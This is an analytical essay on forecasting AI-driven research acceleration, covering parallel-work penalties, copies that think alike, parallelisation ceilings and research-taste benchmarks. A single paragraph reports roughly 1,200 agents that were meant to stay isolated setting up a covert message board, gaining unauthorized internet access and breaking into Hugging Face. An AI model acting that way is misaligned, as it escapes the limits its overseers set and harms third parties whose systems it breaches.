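Davidson and Houlden use 0.6 for λ and say in a footnote that they are "not aware of good evidence" about its value. The footnote refers readers to the notes on Davidson's 2023 model, which used 0.7. Those notes cite a 2020 study of machine learning by Tamay Besiroglu, whose estimates run from 0.02 to 0.13, far below the values used in both models.

One reviewer of the 2023 model cited this gap to argue for a much harsher penalty. The reviewer also thought AI research wastes more effort than most fields, because inexperienced investors fund hopeless projects, competing companies pursue the same innovations, and the United States and China duplicate each other's work. Lowering the exponent from 0.7 to 0.1 delayed full automation in the model by five years, from 2040 to 2045, under its standard settings and by only two years under more aggressive ones.

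Davidson conceded that the penalty might be too mild but gave several reasons for keeping it lower than the published estimates suggest. Davidson had chosen the growth rate of investment mostly by considering how quickly the research community could expand, so a penalty that partly reflects rising salaries would be too harsh. Human researchers also become less able on average as a field grows, but AI workers would not. Davidson added that if parallel work is so inefficient, a company could gain enormously by running fewer copies at higher speed. That may be right, but the 2023 model can't represent the gain because it discounts speed as well as numbers.

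Another commenter objected that many industries have competing firms and ill-informed investors. The reviewer largely agreed but maintained that AI hype makes the investor problem worse. I think a more basic problem with using these arguments to set λ for AI copies is that they concern waste between companies and countries. The copies in a software intelligence explosion would mostly work inside one company, which can see what all of them are doing.

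The value of 0.4 also appears in a thought experiment about slow corporations, by Ryan Greenblatt and the AI forecaster Eli Lifland. Davidson and Houlden describe it as imagining an AI company with a thirtieth of its researchers, each thinking at a thirtieth of normal speed. If that company would make far slower progress than today's companies do, then a change in the opposite direction might speed up progress a great deal. The original discussion uses an exponent of 0.4 to illustrate a strong penalty, under which having 50 times as many workers is equivalent to having workers who are about five times as fast. According to its author, the number was around the harshest penalty they had heard of and probably came from studies of software engineering. The Stockfish estimate would fit that description. But 0.4 is twice the average in the economists' meta-analysis, so it is hardly a lower limit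 on the exponent.

All of this evidence comes from research by humans. The people behind the US productivity figures, the computer vision papers and the changes to Stockfish had different training and employers, and often disagreed about what was worth trying.

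## Does the penalty already include the cost of copies that think alike?

Duplicated work is one of the losses λ represents, so in principle the penalty covers copies that keep having the same ideas. But its size is estimated from historical data on human researchers, who also duplicate each other's work because they read the same papers and follow the same fashions. The estimates already include the loss from that similarity, so the diversity discount is only the additional loss from replacing human researchers with copies.

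Chan and colleagues' recent illustration of how fast progress could accelerate after full automation includes no penalty for parallel work. They average estimates from three fields of AI research, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. With that λ, ten times as many researchers make progress 25 times as fast. In their illustration, the pace of progress rises tenfold in about a year and a half. If copies duplicated enough work to pull λ below 1.01, r would fall below 1 and progress would slow down.

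A human λ doesn't necessarily overstate the value of copies, because the exponent also covers problems that copies might have less of, or not have at all.

### Four losses in one exponent

| Source of loss | Likely effect of replacing people with copies |
|---|---|
| Duplicated ideas | Worse, because all copies share the same weights |
| Coordination | Better, because copies share records easily and need no onboarding |
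| Steps that must happen in order | No change, if the copies think at human speed |
| Less able recruits as the workforce grows | The loss disappears |

The gain in ability is the easiest to defend. In an online discussion, Tom Davidson's co-author on *Rebooting the Singularity*, a paper about runaway AI progress, imagined a company duplicating a talented engineer called Ava. Average ability falls as a company hires more and more engineers, but it wouldn't fall if the company duplicated Ava instead. The duplicates would all start with Ava's ideas and training. The co-author didn't expect this to hold them back much, because engineers can retrain and come up with new ideas.

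The critic in that discussion accepted that the first few duplicates would raise output roughly in proportion, but expected diminishing returns after that, because a company staffed entirely by Avas would have Ava's blind spots everywhere. Both of them expect a handful of duplicates to work well, and they disagree only about how many Avas a company can use before their shared blind spots outweigh their talent.

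If falling ability accounts for half of the stepping-on-toes effect, as Ekerdt and Wu argue, a λ of 0.6 for people becomes 0.8 for copies, whose ability doesn't fall as their number grows. Over a thousandfold increase in the workforce, the extra 0.2 makes progress about four times as fast, so thinking alike would have to eliminate about three quarters of that progress before 0.6 became too optimistic. This rough estimate may count the copies' constant ability twice, since Davidson had already cited it in defense of a mild penalty, and it is unclear how much of the 0.6 reflects it.

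Coordination is a less clear case. According to Trammell, a million AI researchers are useful only if they can make plans that don't overlap, learn from each other's results, spread out over promising directions and combine their work. Most of this is easier for copies, because a new one can begin with the same weights and background information as the rest and can read the whole team's code and experiment logs without years of training.

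In Forethought's model, Davidson and Houlden guess that better communication, including copies that share their internal states, might raise the abilities of large teams by a factor of three to ten. They add this guess to their estimate of how far software can improve before it reaches its limits, and leave the penalty unchanged, with λ at 0.6. The developer of the AI Futures model who agreed that AIs and humans should ideally have different penalties was also responding to a suggestion that AIs might coordinate better, which would be a reason for a milder penalty.

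However, copies are easy to coordinate partly for the same reason that they think alike. If all the copies start with the same weights and notes, nobody has to bring them up to date, but they are also likely to draw the same conclusions from those notes.

Steps that must happen in order slow down people and copies equally. Most computations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones, and Chan and colleagues note that a frontier run can take three months or more.

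Parallel work also loses some efficiency when the steps could happen at the same time. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*, compare testing candidate designs one after another with testing them in parallel. Parallel testing is quicker, but researchers can't stop as soon as something works. Suppose a company has ten designs, each with a 20% chance of success. One researcher who tests them in turn and stops at the first success needs 4.5 tests on average. Ten researchers who test all the designs at once finish in the time of one test, so they are 4.5 times as fast rather than ten times. This is the same loss as a λ of 0.65, even though nobody repeated work or spent time in meetings. Making the ten researchers more varied would not reduce it.

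### A hundred Einsteins

Duplicated ideas are the part of λ that copies probably make worse. Trammell writes that AI instances are now much less diverse than a human team of the same size, and calls this a severe limitation. Even if every instance of Claude Fable 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, were as smart as Einstein, their biases would still be highly correlated. A hundred Einsteins, Trammell suggests, might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than an Einstein and a Bohr. (Einstein never accepted the view, which Niels Bohr defended, that chance is a fundamental part of the theory.)

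The standard equation can't reproduce this example with any λ above zero, because it always makes a hundred researchers faster than two equally able ones. At λ = 0.6, they are about ten times as fast. For the pair to be faster, the equation would have to count the hundred Einsteins as fewer than two researchers, which is a different adjustment from lowering the exponent.

Trammell offers this only as a possibility, and quantum mechanics is a favorable case for it because physicists had to give up assumptions that Einstein wanted to keep. A hundred Einsteins would presumably have quickly worked out the consequences of ideas he already accepted. Much of AI research may be closer to that kind of work. If so, the discount would be small for everyday improvements and large for changes of direction, and no single number would describe both.

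Trammell also expects the limitation to be temporary. Artificial neural networks are much easier to change than human brains, so developers could make the members of an AI team differ through fine-tuning (extra training for a particular purpose) or continual learning (letting a model keep learning from its own experience). Investment in these methods should eventually make AI teams more cognitively diverse than human ones, which would turn the diversity discount into a bonus.

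This is plausible, but the additional training would use computing power, which is scarce in a software intelligence explosion, and the models would no longer strictly be copies. Two models with different weights would probably also be less able to read each other's internal states. A company might therefore have to choose between better communication and more ideas within a team.

A writer who shared Epoch AI's article on the forum LessWrong is more optimistic about coordination. They expect continual learning, and memory that lets AIs exchange complex internal states, to stop agents from making redundant plans, though not in the near term. The main constraint would then be the order in which experiments must happen. But such a system would mainly prevent two agents from working on the same idea, and it is less obvious that it would help them find an idea none of them would have had otherwise.

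### When everyone draws from the same list

Copies are likely to repeat each other because they choose from the same possibilities with the same probabilities. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Does AI Limit Our Creativity*, the researcher Meincke explains that repeated sessions with the same prompt produce fewer distinct ideas "because they all come from the same underlying distribution". An example created for this report, with invented numbers, shows how this loss of distinct ideas depends on the size of the team.

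Suppose each researcher picks one idea to work on, at random and without knowing what the others have picked. Copies pick from 100 equally likely ideas. Human researchers, with their more varied backgrounds, pick from 1,000. If there are K ideas and n picks, any particular idea has a probability of (1 − 1/K)^n of never coming up, so the expected number of different ideas is

K × [1 − (1 − 1/K)^n]

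The table also includes copies that keep a shared record of the ideas they pick, so no copy picks another's idea until every idea has been taken.

| Number of picks | Copies working separately | Copies with a shared record | Humans working separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 63 | 100 | 95 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 632 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |

With ten researchers, the greater similarity between copies hardly matters. When both groups work separately, the copies find 33% fewer ideas than the humans at 100 picks, 84% fewer at 1,000 and 90% fewer at 10,000. Humans also repeat each other's ideas, so their 1,000 picks produce only 632 different ones. A λ estimated from human teams would already include that loss. The diversity discount is the further drop from 632 to 100 with copies.

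When copies share a record, a λ estimated from human researchers appears to penalize small teams of copies too much and large teams too little. A hundred copies with a shared record find more ideas than a hundred people without one. The humans overtake the copies at a little over 105 researchers, and at 1,000 they find more than six times as many ideas. Better records can't change this, because the copies have already found every idea on their list.

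Measuring λ on a small team of copies and applying the result to a large one would also be risky. In a team of 100 copies working separately, 1% more picks produces about 0.58% more ideas. This looks like a λ of 0.58, almost exactly the value in Forethought's model, but the same calculation for a team of 1,000 gives a λ of practically zero.

Real research differs from this example, mostly in ways that make thinking alike less of a handicap. Each result suggests new things to try, so the limit of 100 ideas would apply to each round of research instead of to the whole project. Giving the copies different instructions could also lengthen their list. Some ideas are also better than others, and if the copies concentrate on 100 because those are the best, they lose little by ignoring the other 900.

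Agrawal and colleagues describe how a predictive model makes this kind of concentration useful. The model estimates each candidate design's probability of success, and the researcher tests the most promising designs first. The researcher stops at the first success, or when the predicted benefit of another test is less than its cost. Under suitable conditions, more accurate predictions lead to more successes with less testing.

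The same setup shows what happens when the prediction is wrong. Suppose a test costs 5% of what a success is worth, so only designs with at least a 5% chance are worth testing. If all copies share a model that gives an excellent design a 1% chance, none of them will test it, whether there are ten copies or ten million. If a hundred people instead make independent estimates, and each has a 2% chance of rating the design highly enough to test it, there is an 87% chance that at least one of them will. A company could get around the shared mistake by having some copies test designs that look unpromising, which Agrawal and colleagues treat as exploration to improve later predictions. That requires additional tests, and the company can't run many of them when chips are scarce.

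Shared blind spots also make mistakes harder to catch. If three reviewers each miss a certain kind of flaw 20% of the time, all three miss it in 0.8% of cases when their errors are independent, but in 20% of cases when they are copies that overlook exactly the same flaws. Human reviewers aren't fully independent either, so the real gap between copies and humans would be smaller. The standard equation has no separate term for mistakes that survive review, so a modeler would have to account for them in λ or another parameter.

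### Three forms of the discount

In the example, the exponent falls as the team grows. This is typical of a search through a limited number of ideas, and it conflicts with the constant λ of the standard equation. For independent random picks, a constant λ between 0 and 1 arises only if the probabilities of the ideas follow a power law, at least approximately. The probability of the idea in position k on the list has to be proportional to

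k^(−1/λ)

This is because n picks will usually find the ideas whose probability is above about 1/n, and with these probabilities the number of such ideas is proportional to n^λ. At λ = 0.6, an idea ten times as far down the list is about 1/46 as likely to come up. The list also has to be long enough that the researchers never get near its end. Chan and colleagues caution that the standard equation may not hold for extremely large amounts of research labor.

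Different assumptions about how copies resemble each other lead to different kinds of discount. If every group of ten copies reliably has the same idea, N copies do the work of N/10 independent researchers. Research effort is then (d × N)^λ, where d is the fixed fraction of labor that remains after the discount, 0.1 in this case. This discount slows progress by the same proportion at every workforce size. It doesn't change λ or r, so it can't determine whether progress accelerates by itself.

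Copies might instead consider the same endless list as people but favor the top of it more strongly, which lowers the exponent λ. If the power in the formula above doubles, the probabilities fall off much more steeply and λ drops from 0.6 to 0.3. The loss then grows with every increase in the workforce, and r falls in the same proportion as λ.

A list that runs out limits how many copies are useful. Up to that limit, copies may do as well as people or better, but any more add nothing. Trammell's growth model also limits useful research labor, but its limit is more general, and better technology can raise it.

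The next table shows how each form would affect the pace of progress from labor alone, assuming a λ of 0.6 for human researchers. The discount sizes are arbitrary.

| Discount | Workforce × 10 | Workforce × 1,000 | Workforce × 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 63 | 4,000 |
| Each copy counts as half a researcher | 2.6 | 42 | 2,600 |
| λ falls to 0.4 | 2.5 | 16 | 250 |
| No gain beyond 100 times the original workforce | 4.0 | 16 | 16 |

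An experiment at a single team size could not reliably distinguish between the half discount, the lower exponent and the ceiling. The half discount and the lower exponent give almost the same result with ten times the workforce. The lower exponent and the ceiling give identical results with a thousand times the workforce, but they differ by a factor of 16 with a million times.

A low λ in a forecast also doesn't show that the modeler has allowed for similar copies. In an online comment, Davidson preferred a median of 0.4 and said there was little evidence to determine the value. Davidson and Houlden use 0.6. Uncertainty about the ordinary penalty can therefore change a forecast as much as the lower exponent in the table does.

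A modeler who chooses a lower exponent for copies also has to decide at what team size copies and people are equally productive. Suppose λ is 0.6 for people and 0.4 for copies, and one copy is as productive as one person. Replacing 10,000 people with 10,000 copies would then cut the pace of progress by 84%. If the two teams are instead equally productive at 10,000 members, the replacement doesn't change the pace, and the lower exponent affects only the copies that the company adds afterwards.

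## What if only so many researchers can be used at once?

Suppose software doubles every three months, λ is 0.6 and progress depends on labor alone. According to the standard equation, a company with about seven million times as many researchers would double its software in ten minutes. At a λ of 0.3 it would need about 50 trillion times as many, but under the equation some number of researchers is always enough.

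Trammell objects to every model with this property, whatever its exponent. He gives the example of a robot factory trying to make its robots faster or more cheaply. However many of today's engineers work on this with today's tools, they won't double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, put them in place and test them, probably several times over. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once, and better robots might one day rebuild the factory much more quickly. So the limit can rise over time, but it is finite on any given day.

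Even an enormous number of chips wouldn't get around this limit by running every possible experiment at once. A model with 10 trillion parameters would have 2^(10 trillion) possible settings even if each parameter were a single bit. Storing them all with today's technology would take a structure so large that light would need far longer than the age of the universe to cross it.

Some of the models described earlier already have a ceiling, because scarce experiment compute limits what extra thinking can achieve. But that ceiling goes away if the company buys chips as fast as it adds researchers. Trammell's ceiling applies to all research inputs together, including chips.

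### A ceiling that research can raise

Trammell calls the missing ingredient parallelization technology, meaning whatever lets researchers divide up work, do the parts at the same time and combine the results. One example is Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents so that a single project can use more computing power.

Effective research input is then the smaller of two quantities, the raw input E and the amount P that current parallelization technology can absorb. In the standard equation, this gives

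dA/dt = a × min(E, P)^λ × A^(1 − β)

Below the ceiling, nothing changes. Above it, another copy adds nothing at all, whereas in the standard equation it always adds a little.

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, describe a similar limit for the whole economy. They make the growth rate of technology, A, proportional to h(A) × f(K), where K is the capital doing the research and f can't exceed some maximum however large K becomes. Because f is capped, whether growth explodes depends on the shape of h, and they say economists can only speculate about that.

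Trammell distinguishes three cases by how fast the ceiling rises. The condition for each is easy to find if we assume that the ceiling, P, is proportional to A^m and the number of copies is proportional to A. At m = 0.5, for example, the ceiling doubles each time the number of copies quadruples. Once the ceiling limits research, the returns to research fall from r to m × r, and progress accelerates by itself only if m × r is above 1.

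1. If m is at least 1, the ceiling keeps up with the workforce and the usual result holds.
2. If m is below 1 but above 1/r, there is still an explosion, but it is slower.
3. If m equals 1/r, software grows at a steady percentage rate. Automation may have raised that rate, but it doesn't keep rising.

If m is below 1/r, progress slows down. If r was below 1 to begin with, none of the cases leads to an explosion.

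The table shows how long each doubling of software takes compared with the one before, if the ceiling limits research from the start. One column uses Davidson and Houlden's central values, which give an r of 1.2, and the other uses Chan and colleagues' λ of 1.40 and β of 1.01, which give an r of about 1.4.

| m | Davidson and Houlden | Chan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 97% | 76% |
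| 0.9 | 99% | 84% |
| 0.75 | 102% | 97% |
| 0.5 | 107% | 124% |
| 0 | 119% | 201% |

At m = 0.75, progress accelerates with Chan and colleagues' values but slows down with the other set. Even with their values, a lower m can cause a long delay. If the first doubling takes a month and there are no physical limits, software would become infinitely efficient after about four months at m = 1, six months at m = 0.9 and three years at m = 0.75.

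The closer r is to 1, the less the ceiling can lag behind the workforce. Tadepalli estimates that r for efficiency improvements is 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. At the central value, the ceiling would have to rise at least 93% as fast as the workforce in percentage terms.

### A head start

The ceiling might also be far above the size of the workforce when automation begins. Trammell expects that replacing people with AI could cause a large one-time jump in how many researchers can work together, since copies are easier to coordinate. This would raise P without changing m, so it would postpone the problem.

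Suppose the ceiling starts at a thousand times the initial workforce. The copies reach it after ten doublings of software if it never rises, twenty if m is 0.5, and about a hundred if m is 0.9. Software would almost certainly run into some other limit before a hundred doublings.

With Chan and colleagues' values, progress would be about 15 times as fast after ten doublings and more than 200 times as fast after twenty. So even if a ceiling eventually stops the explosion, progress could speed up dramatically first. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of temporary acceleration a growth spurt. The paper doesn't assume constant exponents, and it describes other ways a spurt could end. For example, AI might rapidly improve one of two necessary algorithms until the other one limits progress.

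Once a company reaches the ceiling, running more copies no longer helps, even with research on raising the ceiling, because the same ceiling limits how many researchers can usefully work on that problem. The company instead needs better coordination tools, which let it use more researchers, who can then develop even better tools. If nothing else raises the ceiling, this feedback loop has to pass its own version of the r > 1 test, using values of λ and β for research on parallelization. Estimates of r for computer vision or chess programs don't provide those values.

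### Experiments that have to wait and work that has to be divided

Trammell gives two reasons for the ceiling. The first is that the steps of an experiment have to happen in order. More chips allow more experiments at once, but they don't shorten any single chain of computations.

Computer scientists express this point as Amdahl's law, which *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) cites as a hard upper bound on the gains from parallel work. Suppose a new generation of AI takes three months of research followed by a three-month training run. Even an unlimited number of researchers could only cut the total from six months to three, because the training run would still take three months.

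Trammell mentions faster chips as one way to shorten the chains. In a software intelligence explosion the hardware is fixed, so the chains would have to be shortened by software that needs fewer steps. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could repeatedly improve a model after its main training run instead of starting again. More efficient training would also help. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. After a year, a three-month run could take one month.

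However, a company that spends the savings on a more capable model still has to wait three months. It gets a bigger improvement, so progress doesn't have to slow down, but it can't change course any more often. Chan and colleagues say there is no direct evidence on how much such delays would slow progress.

The second reason is coordination: somebody has to divide up the thinking and put the results back together.

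More varied copies would mainly help with dividing up the work. In the earlier example of copies choosing from 100 ideas, a shared record kept them from repeating each other but didn't add any ideas. More varied copies would have more ideas to choose from, so more of them could do useful work at once. They wouldn't shorten a training run unless one of them thought of a faster way to train.

Variety from different training could even make results harder to combine. The forum post *we are headed into an extreme compute overhang* argues that copies will collaborate well because a company can apply any fine-tuning to all of them. One reply points out that fine-tuning a model on one task slightly worsens its performance on others, so a company probably couldn't train a million copies separately and merge them into one model of the same size with all their skills.

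### How soon would the ceiling matter?

AIs may be able to exchange complex internal states and so stop making redundant plans, but this answers only the second reason. Trammell and Korinek give a related argument for optimism. Hiring more people adds separate brains that communicate very slowly, whereas a company that spends more on AI can build larger, well-integrated systems instead of more of them. The returns to research spending might then diminish more slowly or even increase. But even a single enormous system would still have to wait for its experiments.

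Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI gave cybersecurity tests to roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation. The agents set up a makeshift message board, gained unauthorized internet access and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. This suggests that a thousand agents can already coordinate without much help, but it doesn't show how much of their work was redundant or whether a hundred would have done as well.

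Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, is much more pessimistic. Naam accepts that more agents can solve many problems faster, but argues that the gains from adding agents shrink very quickly on harder problems and may stop altogether. If so, an AI company could use a vast workforce for thousands of small, separate improvements, but not for the conceptual breakthroughs that an intelligence explosion might require.

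Naam also reports that OpenAI's token use per researcher grew 124-fold, while the number of experiments per researcher grew only 1.6-fold. If tokens measured research labor and experiments measured progress, this would imply an exponent of about 0.1. The gap could reflect a ceiling, but it also has more ordinary explanations. The number of experiments depends on the supply of chips and on how many results the human researchers can handle, and researchers could also make faster progress by choosing better experiments rather than running more.

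The introduction to Naam's essay mentions a possible counterexample: OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids. Many people attribute the solution to a large swarm of agents. But mathematics may suit large swarms unusually well, because the agents don't have to wait for training runs. Showing how much the swarm's size mattered would also require a comparison with a smaller one.

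Davidson has also criticized Trammell's model. One commenter in an online discussion thought the valid criticisms applied to the model's use in predicting timelines (when AI will reach particular milestones), not to its account of takeoff.

The ceiling limits only how fast new ideas arrive, and an economy can grow without new ideas if machines build more machines. Trammell and Korinek show that if AI also automates all production, the growth rate of output keeps rising even when technology improves at a constant percentage rate. A binding ceiling could therefore rule out a software intelligence explosion but still allow explosive economic growth.

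### What the historical record leaves out

Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held back progress more than a shortage of ways to use them. If that is right, historical data contain almost no information about the ceiling, because research rarely reached it. A modeler could estimate λ and β perfectly from a century of human research and still not know whether a company can use a thousand times as many researchers or a million times as many.

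Research may also have been close to the ceiling all along. Trammell and Korinek point out that growth could have stayed constant despite the increase in researchers because the extra researchers had almost no effect, not because ideas became harder to find. In that case, λ and β are both near zero, and automation would do little to raise the growth rate unless it also raised the ceiling. In *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, Trammell notes that people modeling AI have almost always preferred the explanation that ideas became harder to find. The usual estimates can't show which explanation is right, because they determine only the ratio of λ to β.

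We therefore lack three quantities: how high the ceiling is now, how far it would jump when copies replace people, and how fast it rises as software improves. Even the raw input is hard to observe from outside. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much AI companies spend on running models for their own research. They do cite OpenAI's statement that the share of its research compute going to internal AI coding grew a hundredfold in six months. That would be useful evidence if we also had a measure of how much faster research became over the same period.

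Trammell proposes measuring the ceiling directly by giving the same problem to larger and larger groups of agents. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper method, surveying research managers about how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both. The answers would help estimate the exponent at the current size of the workforce. But a team can be far enough below its ceiling to benefit fully from twice as many researchers and still have no use for a thousand times as many.

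## Do better judgment and faster thinking escape the discount?

A company in a software intelligence explosion could improve its AI researchers as well as multiply them. In an online discussion of Forethought's model, Davidson agreed that smarter AI would probably drive most of the progress, because a company that already had so many copies would gain little from adding more. If so, duplicated work might not slow the explosion much, as long as each generation of copies is smarter than the last.

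### How many copies is a smarter researcher worth?

Davidson used invented numbers to illustrate how Forethought's model converts gains in capability into extra copies. In the example, progress becomes 1.5 times as fast if all researchers become one standard deviation more productive, which is about the gap between an average researcher and one who outperforms five out of six colleagues. Tripling the number of researchers would have the same effect, so the model counts the improvement as a tripling of copies. It counts each further standard deviation as another tripling. Researchers good enough to make progress ten times as fast therefore count as about 500 times as many copies.

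One commenter objected that the best AI researchers might soon make advances that no number of humans working in parallel could match. For instance, someone who had memorized and understood the whole internet might easily find ideas that are almost out of reach for everyone else. If so, a new model could have new ideas even if its copies all think alike, because they would think differently from everyone who had worked on the problem before.

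Davidson accepted that no number of average researchers could really replace a super-genius, but argued that the forecast doesn't depend on this, because the number of copies is only a unit of measurement. The forecast requires that the first standard deviation make progress 1.5 times as fast, and that each later one help as much.

That defense is reasonable, but it makes the forecast very sensitive to how much each gain in capability speeds up research. Davidson's median parameters imply that researchers make progress four times as fast when effective training compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) rises tenfold. A rough check based on the AI 2027 survey of researchers gave a speedup of only 2.2 times. Over three tenfold increases, these speedups compound to 64 times and about 11 times. Davidson thought the gap suggested that the model might give too much weight to capability.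 But the lower figure also looked wrong, because it implied that doubling effective training compute would help less than doubling the number of copies.

The diversity discount changes the conversion between capability and numbers, because the conversion depends on how much an extra copy adds. In Davidson's example, the exponent on numbers is about 0.37, since 3^0.37 is 1.5. If copies are so alike that this exponent falls by half, matching the same gain in capability takes nine times as many copies instead of three. The smarter researchers still make progress 1.5 times as fast. A modeler who lowers the exponent but still treats the capability gain as a tripling of copies therefore wrongly applies the discount to intelligence as well as numbers.

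With Davidson and Houlden's central values, exempting capability gains from the discount can decide whether progress accelerates. In the earlier example, similarity lowered λα from 0.3 to 0.2 and r from 1.2 to 0.8. If half of each software improvement, in the model's units, comes from capability, and the lower exponent applies only to the half from extra copies, then r = (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.2)/0.25 = 1, the threshold for acceleration. An even split is plausible, since Davidson and Houlden double one of their early estimates of r to account for capability.

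But the evidence on capability also comes from human teams. The survey figures behind Davidson's check compare a laboratory of median researchers with one of top researchers, who would all be different people. A laboratory staffed by copies of one top researcher might gain less.

### Research taste as a multiplier

The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* predicts that better research taste would be the main driver of any software intelligence explosion. The model multiplies experiment throughput by taste, so a company that doubles its taste gets twice as much from every experiment, which eases the shortage of chips.

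The model gives the median human researcher a taste of 1. In its original version, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has a taste of 3.7, so each standard deviation multiplies taste by about 1.5. An AI's taste rises by the same number of standard deviations each time effective compute doubles. AI replaces the researchers whose taste is worse than its own, and the company's taste is the average after these replacements. This average rises slowly at first, then faster as AI replaces more people. Once AI surpasses the best human, the company's taste equals the AI's, because every copy has the same taste.

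A critic suggested that a simple average underrates the best people, because they set the direction for everyone else. One of the developers replied that they had planned to change the averaging but ran out of time, and that the model also leaves out how human and AI taste might complement each other.

Taste can sustain acceleration without any help from coding or additional chips. If taste doubles m times when effective compute doubles, and experiment throughput stays constant, the percentage growth rate of software is proportional to

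A^(m − β)

Progress therefore accelerates by itself if m is greater than β. The developers call this a taste-only singularity. The condition does not include λ, so even a severe penalty on parallel coding can't prevent such a singularity. In the original version, its probability was 38% under Eli Lifland's parameters.

Large gains in research may not require superhuman taste. METR's simpler model leaves out such taste, yet most of its simulations reach 300 to 3,000 times the research output by 2035. That forecast assumes a growing supply of chips.

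### What TasteVal measured

Until recently, modelers set these taste parameters mostly by judgment. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures part of research taste directly. It splits each research project between two AI agents. The model under evaluation, called the Researcher, designs experiments and interprets the results. A second agent, the same in every run, writes the code and reports back, so that a model's coding ability doesn't affect its score.

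The benchmark has eight AI research tasks, such as selecting training data or making a model resist malicious prompts. Each run has one H100, a high-end AI chip, and ends after 40 hours of chip use or 120 hours in total. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, and at least two attempted each task under the same limits, with the same coding agent. The best human attempt on each task became the baseline. They then ran 20 AI models six times on each task.

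The main result is a compute multiplier. A model that needs 20 chip-hours to reach a score that took the expert 40 has a multiplier of 2. The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, reached 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37) at an average cost of $282 per run, compared with $9,123 for the experts. The multiplier of leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since.

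That acceleration appears only in how quickly models reach a given score. The quality of their final results has improved at a steady rate, with scores doubling about every 15 months. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because doubling a score can take much more than twice the compute. Still, an intelligence explosion would require models to go far beyond an expert's result, not just reach it with fewer experiments.

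The models mostly succeeded by tuning and combining known methods. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 of the solutions that models submitted as final, and none contained a newly invented component. The human experts' solutions contained none either, so the absence may reflect the tasks as much as the models. The models were more clearly weak at judging whether a result was real. The strongest humans first measured how much scores varied between identical runs and later ignored improvements smaller than that. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check a result.

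Jaffe and Sherburn also put their estimate into the AI Futures Model, using the parameters Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project chose in August 2026. With those parameters, taste doubles roughly every 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general AI capability. On TasteVal, taste has recently doubled every 4.6 points. Using the faster rate raises the probability of a taste-only singularity from 51% to 88% and moves the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028.

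Cunningham and colleagues' analysis of self-improvement left out taste, and adding it has a similar effect. Algorithmic progress then sustains itself over most of the range they consider plausible, provided that AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people. If people still receive a third of the spending, progress sustains itself only in the upper half of the range, and nowhere in the range once experiments take more than about 30% of the budget.

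Jaffe and Sherburn call these calculations naive extrapolations. The calculations assume that the recent trend continues, that it carries over from one chip to a frontier laboratory, and that the unmeasured parts of taste improve just as fast. One unmeasured part is choosing which problems to work on, and other evidence suggests that AI is weaker there. When Anthropic tested whether models could pick the better of two AI safety research proposals, Fable 5 agreed with expert preferences 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers. The experts may have been wrong, since nobody had carried out the proposals to see which worked. TasteVal also depends heavily on having a clear measure of success. On four tasks, withholding the scoring method roughly halved Opus 5.0's multiplier, although the sample was too small for the drop to be statistically significant.

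The model's developers have responded more cautiously. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland raised the estimated rate of improvement in AI taste from 2.1 to 2.3 standard deviations per year of progress at the 2025 pace after seeing early TasteVal results, while Kokotajlo left it at 3. At Kokotajlo's rate, a year of such progress would take an AI from the taste of a median researcher to nearly that of the top one in a thousand. The group's forecasts have since moved much further, mainly because METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect an AI that makes human researchers obsolete to arrive in 2027.

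### One taste means one set of mistakes

TasteVal tests one Researcher at a time and averages the results over separate runs, so a takeoff model needs a further assumption about how well a million copies with the same taste choose experiments. The AI Futures Model uses the average taste of a company's researchers as the company's taste. In the model, a million copies with a taste of 4 therefore choose experiments exactly as well as one copy does. The average doesn't measure how often the copies make the same mistakes.

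*Pseudocode for the model*, a set of working notes on a takeoff simulation, defines taste more concretely. A team with a taste of 4 draws four experiments at random and runs the best one. Each team makes its own draw, so ten teams consider up to 40 different experiments. Ten copies of one model might instead keep proposing the same four. The notes list varying taste between teams as a later task.

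Statisticians have a standard way to count judgments that partly agree. Suppose n copies rate the same research direction equally reliably, and c is the correlation between any two copies' errors. The average of their ratings is as accurate as the average of

n / [1 + (n − 1)c]

independent ratings. Averaging cancels the errors that differ between copies but leaves the errors they share. However many copies a company adds, they never count as more than 1/c independent opinions.

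| Correlation between errors | 10 copies | 1,000 copies | 1,000,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Even if the correlation between their errors is only 0.1, a million AI copies are no better than ten independent judges. Agreeing on correct answers does not reduce their value. Human researchers' errors are correlated too, so the diversity discount should include only the difference between the copies' correlation and the humans'.

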